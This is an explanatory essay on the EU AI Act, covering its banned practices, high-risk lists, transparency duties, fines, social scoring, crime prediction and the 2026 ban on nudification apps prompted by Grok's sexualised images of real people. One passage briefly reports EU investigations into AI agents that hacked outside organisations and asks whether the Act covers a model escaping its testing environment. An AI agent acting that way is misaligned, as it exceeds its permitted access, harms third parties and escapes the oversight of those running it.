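# The EU AI Act's banned uses, high-risk uses and transparency duties, and how they are explained to the public

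## How the AI Act sorts uses of AI

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, allows others only under strict requirements, and for a third group requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine or looking at machine-made content. Most uses fall under none of these rules. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the law with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most other regulators have issued.

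The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The main change so far is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It added bans, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and softened the duty to train staff.

Much of the law depends on people who are not lawyers. Companies mostly classify their own systems, and of the uses on the Act's main high-risk list, only the biometric ones can require an outside assessor. Someone who loses a job or is refused a loan because of software has to suspect that a rule exists before they can complain that it was broken.

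### Risk, and who carries the duties

Article 3 of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 3*, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The idea comes from product safety. EU law first used the concept of risk to control environmental, health and safety hazards, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall explain in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026). The EU's 2019 regulation on the surveillance of products contains a similar definition.

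Engineers can measure a toaster's risks well enough by counting burns and fires. But the AI Act also protects fundamental rights such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial, and there is no agreed unit for measuring harm to those. An EU court once awarded €400 for an unlawful transfer of one person's data, but that amount gives little guidance for other cases. In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission concluded that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money.

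Risk is also hard to calculate. The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them, so a system with a 30% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm and a 70% chance of doing none has an expected risk of 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 0 = 300. But the answer depends on what one counts as an event. If a chatbot harms a user in one conversation out of 100,000, the risk per conversation looks negligible, but over a million conversations a year it means about ten cases of harm, and almost certainly at least one.

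Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act puts severity ahead of probability. With certain exceptions, it bans police from using live face recognition in public places, however unlikely any single scan is to hurt anyone. Multiplying probability by severity could rate the same system as low risk. Their reading fits the text well. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which a company that gathers hardly any data on harm can report a probability near zero and argue for a lower risk level. They predict this from companies' incentives and did not observe it, but they found no method of calculation in the Commission's documents that would rule it out.

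Legislators assessed most of the risks in advance and wrote the results into lists, so a company's main task is to check whether its own use is on one. In practice, few people work out the probability and severity of harm themselves, but these still matter at particular points, for example when a company claims an exemption from the high-risk rules.

The Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. Under the definitions that Digital Policy Alert reproduces, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. If a hospital buys software to rank emergency patients, the software firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The patients are affected persons, meaning people about whom, or toward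 whom, somebody uses the system. A hospital that wrote the software itself would be both provider and deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot for holiday tips is not a deployer, because the use is personal, and is not a provider either. According to Eduverse's guide to the consolidated text, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, affected persons can complain to the authorities and, for certain decisions, obtain an explanation.

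### The levels

The names in quotation marks below are the ones that official explanations commonly use.

| Level | Article | Example | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice ("unacceptable risk") | 5 | Mass scraping of faces from the internet for a recognition database | Ban | 2 February 2025; two newer bans, 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk system, by area of use | 6(2) and Annex III | Software that filters job applications | Mandatory requirements | 2 December 2027 |
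| High-risk system, by product | 6(1) and Annex I | Software in a medical device that looks for tumours | Mandatory requirements, as part of the product's own safety assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties ("limited risk") | 50 | Customer service chatbot | Notice to people; machine-readable marks in AI-made content | 2 August 2026; marks from older systems, 2 December 2026 |
| Minimal risk | None (Article 95 encourages voluntary codes) | Spam filter | No mandatory requirements for the system | No date |

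*High-risk AI systems*, a summary by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the mandatory requirements for these systems include risk management over the system's whole life, quality criteria for training and test data, and technical documentation that the provider draws up before the system goes on the market. The duty to support staff in learning about AI, by contrast, applies to providers and deployers at every risk level, including the lowest.

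General-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots, fall outside these levels. Legislators added separate rules for them after the original proposal. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

### What the Act bans

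Article 5 now has ten lettered points:

- (a) harmful manipulation and deception
- (b) harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- (ba) realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent
- (bb) child sexual abuse material
- (c) social scoring
- (d) predictions that an individual will commit a crime, where they rest solely on profiling or personality traits
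- (e) untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build or expand recognition databases
- (f) emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons
- (g) biometric categorisation to deduce protected characteristics, such as political opinions or sexual orientation
- (h) real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible places, with exceptions

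The European Commission's *AI Act*, its main public page on the law, lists nine prohibited practices, while the online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* lists ten. They differ only in how they count points (ba) and (bb), which the 2026 amendment inserted. The Commission merges the two into a single ninth item about sexual content, and the guide counts them separately. Merging them is natural enough because they share a starting date and a set of conditions, but they are separate offences. The depicted person's consent matters under (ba) but not under (bb).

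Short labels of this kind hide how narrow the bans are. Harmful manipulation is a good example, because the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's copy of the article, strings together several conditions that must all hold:

- **Technique.** The system works on people below the level of consciousness, or uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
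- **Effect on behaviour.** The aim or the result is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- **Significant harm.** The distortion causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a hotel-booking assistant falsely claims that only one room is left, and a guest rushes to book and pays €30 more than necessary. The assistant has deceived the guest and arguably caused a decision they would not otherwise have made. But the harm is hardly significant, so the ban does not apply, although consumer law may. An investment assistant that invents testimonials to suit each user and persuades a pensioner to move their life savings into a worthless product meets every condition of the ban. The ban can apply before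 the harm happens, as long as it is reasonably likely. The provider does not have to aim to distort anyone's behaviour, because an actual effect also counts, but the word "purposefully" leaves room to argue about how much intent the technique itself requires.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is defined by who is targeted rather than by the technique used. It covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, and it again requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Deception is not required, so a system that detects when people are in financial distress and offers them ruinous loans at that moment could fall under the ban even if everything in the offer is true.

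Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* stresses that uses of AI must be assessed case by case under Article 5. To help with this, the European Commission published its long *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* in February 2025, but they are not binding, and the EU Court of Justice has the final say. People who read "harmful manipulation" in a list of banned practices and feel tricked by an advertisement will often wrongly conclude that the advertiser broke the AI Act.

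### Two routes to high-risk status

The better-known route runs through Annex III. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, a copy that the non-profit keeps online, has eight areas, each with its own specific uses:

1. **Biometrics:** remote identification, categorisation by sensitive attributes, and emotion recognition. One-to-one checks that people are who they claim to be stay out.
2. **Critical infrastructure:** safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
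3. **Education and vocational training:** admission, grading, decisions on the level of education someone can reach, and detection of cheating in tests.
4. **Employment:** targeted job advertisements, filtering of applications, evaluation of candidates, promotion and dismissal, monitoring, and allocation of tasks by behaviour or personality.
5. **Essential services:** public benefits, credit scores (but not fraud detection), pricing of life and health insurance, emergency calls, and triage of emergency patients.
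6. **Law enforcement:** polygraphs, the reliability of evidence, profiling during investigations, and the risk that someone will become a victim, offend or reoffend.
7. **Migration, asylum and border control:** polygraphs, assessment of the risks a traveller poses, examination of applications, and identification of people, apart from checks of travel documents.
8. **Justice and democratic processes:** help for judges in researching and applying the law, and systems meant to influence elections or how people vote.

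Annex III lists specific uses within each area, so not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out. For example, a program that draws up a school's timetable is used in education but is not listed in the annex. A listed use is presumed to be high-risk. The provider can rebut this presumption in narrow circumstances, but never where the system profiles people.

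The other route to high-risk status is through product safety law. Under Article 6(1), in the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system is high-risk if two conditions hold. First, it must be a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product (roughly, a part that protects people or property, or endangers them if it fails). Second, that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that searches X-ray images for tumours would normally be high-risk, because the EU's medical device regulation is in Annex I and software that doctors use for diagnosis normally belongs to a class that needs an outside assessment. A pedometer app that makes no medical claims is not a medical device, so this route does not apply to it, even if its algorithm is advanced.

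For AI in regulated products, existing product law determines the classification and supplies most of the procedure. A medical device manufacturer, for example, goes through the medical device assessment, which also covers the AI requirements. This applies even if the device also appears in Annex III, as triage software might. Where a product law lets manufacturers choose a procedure that relies on harmonised technical standards, they keep that choice when the product contains AI. The European Union's 2026 amendment further reduces the overlap by requiring the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already gives equal protection, so that the matching duties in the AI Act can be limited. Machinery no longer follows this route, and its AI requirements will come through the machinery regulation instead.

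### Where the official pyramid misleads

Since proposing the AI Act in 2021, the Commission has explained it with a pyramid that has unacceptable risk at the tip, then high risk, then limited risk, and minimal or no risk at the base. On its public page, the Commission introduces the pyramid by stating that the Act defines four levels of risk. This is not literally true, though it does little harm as a first introduction.

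The Act's articles have no "limited risk" category. Article 50 lists situations in which people must get a notice or content must carry a mark, and these duties apply without any finding that the system poses limited risk. Explainers sort the same duties in different ways. Gasiola and colleagues omit "limited risk" and count three levels, because legal scholars have argued that it is not a distinct level. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* redraws the pyramid with "transparency risk" in that layer. Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels* groups customer service chatbots with spam filters and computer games, under "no or minimal rules such as transparency obligations".

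An AI system can fall into more than one of the Act's legal levels, which the separate layers of a pyramid also fail to show. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers is high-risk because of its purpose, and the applicants must also be told that they are talking to a machine. An image generator that has to mark its output can also be banned if it readily produces nude pictures of real people and its provider has not put adequate safeguards in place.

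Finally, a system's layer depends mostly on its use, but the picture can lead people to ask which layer "a chatbot" or "face recognition" belongs to. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts from the intended purpose that the provider specifies. The same language model can write dialogue for a game, which is minimal risk apart from any marking duty, or rank job candidates, which is high-risk. A company that repurposes a general chatbot for hiring becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. The original provider then has to cooperate and hand over information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a conversion.

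Some rules still depend on the technology itself. Under the new bans on sexual content, a provider can break the law with a system intended for something harmless. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this can happen when the system's design, training or capabilities make the forbidden output foreseeable and reproducible, and reasonable safeguards are missing.

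### Dates, fines and enforcers

The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the chapter on penalties did not apply until 2 August 2025, so for six months the bans applied without the Act's fines. The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers whose generative systems were already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to build in machine-readable marks. The bans on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material took effect on that same day in December.

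The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for products. Because technical standards and national authorities were late, the amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If one unit is sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A recruitment tool that launches in November 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

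Fines have a ceiling that depends on the breach:

- **Prohibited practices:** €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.
- **Most other duties,** including those on transparency: €15 million or 3%.
- **Misleading information to authorities:** €7.5 million or 1%.
- **Breaches by providers of general-purpose models:** €15 million or 3%.

For a large company the higher figure applies in each case, so a firm with €1 billion in turnover could pay up to €70 million for a prohibited practice. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with €5 million in turnover could pay at most €350,000 for the same practice. Jarovsky, in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), describes an odd result for "small mid-caps", the next size up. They get the lower figure for a missing mark but the higher one for a prohibited practice, so a company with €100 million in turnover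 risks up to €3 million for a missing mark and up to €35 million for a prohibited practice.

Enforcement falls mostly to each member state's market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems and can order corrections or impose fines. The AI Office, a Commission body, has sole charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the same provider, or a company in its group, developed. National authorities keep some of these systems, including AI in regulated products and certain systems for police, borders, banks and courts. The AI Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. An employer that uses another company's chatbot to sort applicants answers to its national authority. Where the AI Office is in charge, it can inspect premises, copy records, demand access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average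 daily income or turnover until the company complies.

It is unclear whether there are enough staff to use these powers. Days before its powers began, the Commission's unit for evaluating general-purpose models had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* described enforcement of the bans as highly scattered, with several authorities in a country responsible for different prohibitions, and found that no authority had announced any action.

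In October 2026 the EU was investigating the developers OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and it was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes its testing environment. No fine under the Act appears to be on public record as of early December 2026. The AI Office must publish its non-compliance decisions, so a fine resulting from one would be hard to miss, but a small fine from a national authority might attract little notice.

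## Social scoring and crime prediction

The European Commission's public list of bans has a two-word entry, "social scoring", which readers could take to cover credit scores, passengers' ratings of drivers, or a welfare office's fraud checks. Most of these are usually legal, because the ban applies only to scores that meet every condition in Article 5(1)(c).

### The conditions of the social scoring ban

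The social scoring ban concerns AI systems that evaluate or classify people, individually or in groups. The result can be a number, a ranking or a label. The ban generally does not cover scores for companies, or passengers' star ratings, because the star ratings only add up human opinions.

The evaluation must also extend over "a certain period of time". In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission takes this to exclude a one-off rating based on data from a single situation. An evaluation of people in a refugee camp would meet the condition if the authorities used data collected over time by cameras and motion sensors to work out who might try to abscond.

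The score must be based on social behaviour or personal characteristics, whether the system knows, infers or predicts them. The Commission reads both terms broadly, so social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics include income, health, address and type of car. Genicot, in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, concludes that almost any AI score of an individual fits this definition, including an ordinary credit score. Whether a score is illegal therefore depends mainly on how people use it.

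The ban applies only if the score leads to worse treatment or could do so. According to the European Commission, singling someone out for an extra inspection is enough, even if they suffer no actual damage. Rewards can count too, since moving one family up the housing queue moves another down. The AI score does not have to be the only cause of the treatment, but it must carry enough weight in the decision. A system can still be banned if an official signs off on the final decision. The ban can also apply when a different organisation produced the score, a point the Commission draws from the EU Court of Justice's ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA.

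Finally, the ban applies only if the treatment meets at least one of two conditions. The first is that it takes place in a social context unrelated to the one where the data originated. The Commission's example is a public labour agency that uses marital status and data on chronic illness to decide which unemployed people deserve support. Poland abandoned a similar system as unconstitutional. The second is that the treatment is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour, as when a municipality withdraws people's benefits partly because they returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day.

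### Who may not score, and what stays legal

The 2021 proposal would have banned social scoring only "by public authorities or on their behalf", as quoted in *Comments on the European Proposal for the AI Regulation* by ETSI, a European standards body. It also covered only evaluations of "trustworthiness". According to Genicot, the EU's data protection authorities suggested extending the ban to companies, and the Council and the Parliament agreed. The final text contains neither limit. An insurer that obtains people's spending data from a bank and uses AI to set their life insurance premiums based on it could now break the law, if the data have nothing to do with the risk it insures.

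The European Commission lists many kinds of scoring that remain legal. Lenders may score borrowers on relevant financial data. A car insurer may charge a driver more because a device in the car has recorded speeding, provided the increase is proportionate to the risk. An online shop may offer quicker refunds to customers who rarely return items, as long as everyone else can still use the normal process. In these cases the data come from the activity being scored, and the consequences are modest. If a market surveillance authority asks, the provider and the deployer must show that their data are relevant and the treatment is justified.

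The guidelines are less clear about refugee camps. Watching refugees to predict who will abscond may be illegal social scoring. But the Commission lists data on refugees' "behavioural compliance" in camps as a legitimate basis for decisions about resettlement or employment, on the grounds that the data are relevant. A refugee refused resettlement might well dispute that, and the guidelines leave relevance largely to other laws and case-by-case judgement.

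### The Dutch benefits scandal and SyRI

Several of the Commission's examples resemble real events in the Netherlands. In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their benefits. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. AlgorithmWatch (2025), a campaign group, blames a biased algorithm for flagging innocent people and leaving many in financial ruin.

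The European Commission's version of the case covers failures beyond the algorithm. A tax authority profiles people who receive child benefits and sorts suspects into categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence", using criteria that include low income and dual nationality. Officials then stop the payments, demand repayment and deny the families the usual arrangements for paying off debts. The Commission counts this as social scoring on both grounds, because the data come from unrelated contexts and the treatment is disproportionate. It cites a 2017 report by the Dutch National Ombudsman on 232 families whom the authority had treated too harshly.

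The tax authority also kept a register of fraud signals, the FSV, containing information from its own systems, other public bodies and third parties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch data protection authority found the register unlawful because it had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose.

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a Dutch system that linked records from different government bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court objected in particular that outsiders could not check how the system worked.

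Human rights law and data protection law were enough to stop SyRI and the FSV before the AI Act existed, but both systems had already been running for years. The AI Act adds a ban on selling such systems, which an authority can apply before harm occurs.

### One welfare office, three versions

Suppose a welfare office uses AI to choose which housing benefit applicants to check for fraud. The system scores each applicant's risk from several years of their records, and applicants with high scores wait longer and get a visit from an inspector.

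The ban on social scoring does not apply if the system compares the income that applicants declare with income records that the office lawfully holds. The European Commission accepts that authorities have a legitimate interest in checking benefits and may use data relevant to those benefits. The system is still probably high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* summarises Annex III as covering AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The exception for fraud detection applies only to the separate entry on credit scores. The office could argue that its system only selects files and leaves eligibility to a caseworker, but a score that delays an application comes close to evaluating eligibility. If the entry on benefits applies, the office cannot use the exemption for minor tasks, because the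 system profiles people.

Until the postponed high-risk duties apply to the office's system, the applicants' main protection is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires the office to have a legal basis for using the records and to use only the data it needs, and it restricts decisions made without human involvement.

**Social contacts.** If the office adds data on whom applicants know and what they post online, the system is banned, because the extra inspection is unfavourable treatment and the data come from contexts with no apparent connection to housing benefit. The Commission gives almost the same example, a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from behaviour on social platforms, performance at work or whether someone has an internet connection. The office would probably also breach the GDPR's rule against reusing personal data for an incompatible purpose.

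The third version raises an applicant's fraud score because of their nationality. It is very likely banned as well, since the Commission's examples of illegal criteria include a spouse's nationality and dual nationality. The office may still check nationality where the right to a benefit depends on it, but it may not treat a foreign passport as a sign of dishonesty. EU non-discrimination law can apply too, because selecting people by nationality often means selecting them by ethnic origin.

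The ban might not cover the crudest form of the nationality version. If an official filters a spreadsheet for foreign applicants and sends all of them to an inspector, the official is not using an AI system and arguably is not evaluating anyone over time. The AI Act would then not apply, although the practice is at least as unfair as the automated one. The applicants would have to rely on non-discrimination and data protection law.

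### The Chinese citizen score

The EU had China in mind when it wrote the ban. China announced a Social Credit System in 2014, and many people believe the government now gives every citizen a single score that rises and falls with their behaviour. Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, presented the ban in similar terms in 2023, saying that China used social scoring to control individuals.

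Genicot, drawing on earlier research, describes China's social credit system as far from fully implemented. Much of what exists consists of blacklists, for example of people who ignore court judgments, and records of whether companies follow regulations. Points for good citizenship come mostly from local schemes. Changsha proposed one in which residents would gain points for giving blood or volunteering with the Communist Youth League, and lose them for traffic violations or not paying their employees. Genicot suggests that the closest Western equivalent is the points-based driving licence, although it only penalises conduct that is already illegal.

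The EU ban on social scoring can apply to a label that one insurer attaches to one group of customers. The scorer need not be a government, and the score need not be a single number, cover everybody or take in a person's whole life. Readers who have the popular picture of social scoring in mind will look for a system with all of these features, and the European Commission does give such a system as an example.

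European governments have been doing things similar to social scoring for decades, so the picture is also misleading in making the practice look foreign. In 1970 the French health ministry designed GAMIN, which used data from medical check-ups and details such as the parents' occupation to identify children who might need medical or social help. Genicot recounts that the system was more likely to flag children from the poorest families, and that a flag could lead to compulsory referral to special education. Criticism of GAMIN helped bring about a 1978 French law against decisions based solely on automated profiles, and the GDPR's rule on automated decisions descends from that law.

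### Predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) bans scores that predict whether a particular person will commit a crime, if they are based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. The Act's examples of such characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. Unlike the social scoring ban, this ban applies even if the prediction does not lead to worse treatment.

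The European Commission gives the example of a police system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status, which would likely violate the ban on crime prediction. A police tool that rates a child as a future offender because a brother or a friend has a high score would likely violate it too. A tax authority can break the same rule if it searches everyone's tax returns for likely criminals using dual nationality, birthplace and number of children. The tax example also counts as social scoring. The version of the welfare office example that uses nationality could also fall under both bans if it predicted criminal fraud from a profile alone.

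The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". The Commission wants any additional information to be real, substantial and meaningful, so that police cannot get around the ban by adding a token fact to a profile. The article also explicitly exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, if police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because the pair have been discussing arms purchases in dark web chat groups, they may use AI to combine records of the suspects' number plates with information about places at risk. The exception does not apply if the software picks the suspects and an officer looks for reasons afterwards.

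Tools that assess individuals but fall outside the ban are usually high-risk. One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system is a tool that helps courts estimate the probability of severe or repeated partner violence when they decide on restraining orders.

High-risk status does not guarantee that a tool works. The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec around 44,000 times a year to estimate whether people would reoffend. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data, and the justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. The Commission had cited a study of OxRec in its 2025 guidelines to illustrate the opportunities of crime prediction. The ban would probably not apply to OxRec, because the people it scored had generally been convicted already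 and so there were objective facts about them.

Some predictions are outside the ban altogether:

- **Places.** Police may forecast which streets will see burglaries. If they then use a street's score to rate a person who lives there, the system counts as profiling that person.
- **Administrative offences.** Predicting petty traffic offences or irregularities in tax returns is not predicting crime, although EU courts can look behind a country's own label for an offence.
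- **Companies' own interests.** A shop or bank may look for irregular transactions to protect itself. A bank that screens customers for money laundering because the law requires it can fall under the ban, unless it sticks to the data and human checks that the law prescribes.
- **National security.** The whole AI Act leaves out systems used exclusively for this purpose, while a system sold for both security and police work must comply.

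### Are the bans too narrow?

Critics have complained about the scope of Article 5 from the beginning. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe's *Recommendations on the Commission's AI Regulation Proposal* (2021) objected to "too many exceptions" and accused the Commission of trivialising the risks of predictive policing. Legislators partly answered that complaint in the final Act by banning some predictions about individual offenders, which the proposal had treated as high-risk. But AlgorithmWatch described the prohibitions as partial when they took effect, and *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), an academic chapter, also finds their scope limited.

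The critics have a good case based on the Act's text. Each ban applies only when several conditions are met at once, and companies and authorities are the first to assess their own systems. The social scoring ban is also not meant to affect evaluations for a specific purpose that comply with EU and national law. A government might therefore try to legalise a dubious score by passing a statute that declares the data relevant, and SyRI did have a statutory basis.

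Genicot gives the most developed reply, arguing that the social scoring ban is broad because it applies to the use of a score, whatever its designers intended. A legal credit score could become illegal if a landlord bought it to choose a tenant or an employer bought it to choose an employee. A score with a single, specific purpose can also break the law if its consequences are disproportionate. The GDPR allows automated decisions with a person's explicit consent, for a contract or under national law, but the social scoring ban has no such exceptions.

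I find this reply fairly convincing on the wording.

No court has tested this broad reading, though, and Genicot himself leaves open whether judges will accept it. The Commission's guidelines agree with him on several points, but this is weak confirmation, because he shared a draft with the team writing them and some of his statements went into the text. The European Commission insists that national law must itself comply with EU law, so passing a statute like the one behind SyRI would not automatically make a score legal, but someone would still have to challenge it.

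The case for the crime prediction ban is weaker, because "solely" is a much harder condition to meet. Most police forces have some facts about the people they assess, and the dispute will be about whether those facts are substantial enough. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a system outside this ban will still be high-risk, with duties such as human oversight. That is broadly true of predictions about individuals, but Annex III does not list forecasts about places. If a police force sent more patrols to a neighbourhood because an algorithm rated it as dangerous, neither the ban nor the high-risk rules would apply, even though residents would be stopped more often.

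## Nudification apps and the ban added in 2026

A nudification app turns an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a realistic picture of that person naked. Such apps spread for years before the EU banned them, and they are now simple enough for children to use (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). But the biggest public outcry was over Grok, a mainstream chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI develops and offers inside the social network X.

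### The Grok images

LexisNexis reported that a new editing feature let X users alter pictures of real people with prompts such as "put her in a bikini". Users replied to someone's photo with a request, and Grok posted the result publicly.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, made the earliest systematic count. Its report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), covers 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. People in minimal clothing were in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. AI Forensics used a Google model to estimate ages and found that about 2% of the images, or some 400, showed people who looked 18 or younger.

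The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit watchdog, estimated that Grok made roughly 3 million sexualised images over the 11 days it studied, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It classed 65% of a sample of 20,000 images as sexualised and applied that share to the about 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. The New York Times (2026) also tried to estimate the total, using two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from the first week of January.

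These figures are rough because the researchers used different definitions and relied on AI to sort the images. The counts also don't show who had consented. The best indirect evidence on consent is in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), which found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts. Few of the people pictured are likely to have consented.

In early January an admission of "lapses in safeguards" appeared on the Grok account, while Musk put the responsibility on users who made illegal content. X later announced that it had stopped Grok from editing people into revealing clothing, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. By 13 and 14 January the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, which suggests that the company could have acted earlier. But the restrictions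 did not cover Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found that users could still produce full nudity and sexual acts. Months later, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

Several countries banned Grok. The British regulator Ofcom urgently contacted X and xAI, according to Newswav's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X*. AI Forensics passed suspected images of minors to French regulators.

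Members of the European Parliament pushed to add a ban to the Digital Omnibus, a bill already in progress that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits the Irish member Michael McNamara, a rapporteur for the bill, with leading the effort. Parliament and Council reached a deal in May 2026. Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), and the Council approved it on 29 June (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). The ban applied less than a year after the Grok images appeared, whereas the original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

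### What the wording covers

Point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The material is legal if the person consents, but the consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and must cover that particular generation or manipulation. Posting a beach photo or once sending a nude picture to a partner does not count as consent to a new nude image made with AI.

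Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material as defined in a 2011 EU directive, including wholly synthetic material. It exempts cases where national law provides a "without right" defence, for example for police investigations. The European Union also had safety testing in mind, since developers would otherwise risk breaking the ban by checking whether their own safeguards work.

Paragraph 1a then narrows both bans. A provider breaks them by marketing a system, or putting it into service, in either of these situations:

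1. The system's intended purpose is to generate or manipulate such material.
2. The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

A single one-off output would not be enough to break the law, because it is not reproducible. The safeguards have to prevent the material reliably, account for foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that the provider notices or that others report. A company with good filters at launch could therefore break the law a year later by ignoring complaints.

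A deployer breaks the bans only if it uses a system in order to make the forbidden material. An advertising agency that uses an image generator with weak safeguards for product photos does not break them, even if the generator accidentally produces a nude picture.

The ban probably doesn't cover everyone who uses an app to make such images, although Stanciuc writes that it does. Purely personal use does not make someone a deployer, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home may fall outside the ban. One could argue that abusing another person is never purely personal, especially if the picture then circulates at school, but criminal law is the more obvious remedy.

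### What stays outside

Paragraph 1b exempts edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of a sexual act. Recital 12, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the law, adds detail. The European Union leaves the following outside point (ba):

- nude pictures that do not depict an identifiable person
- realistic pictures of partly undressed people, if no intimate parts are visible and no sexually explicit activity takes place
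- cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, and artistic nudes that are not realistic
- medical uses such as mammograms and anatomical simulations, with the patient's consent, or without it where the patient cannot consent, as in an emergency
- a new background, a caption or better contrast on an existing intimate picture

Only the person's face, voice or body has to be realistic. A convincing nude of a politician on the moon would meet this condition, even if the body looks nothing like the politician's real one.

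The exclusion for partly undressed people means that the ban would probably not have covered many of the pictures that caused the outcry, because a bikini normally hides the body parts that the recital lists. The deepfake labelling duties might still apply to those pictures. The New York Times also found Grok images of women drenched with fluids or holding sex toys, which an authority could argue show sexually explicit activity. The ban would much more clearly cover the fully nude images that Grok's website produced.

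### Four cases

A website that advertises undressing women in photos is the simplest case, because its purpose is to produce the forbidden material. Recital 12 could allow such a site if it served only people who consent, but the operator would need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A box that the uploader ticks does neither, because it records only the uploader's claim.

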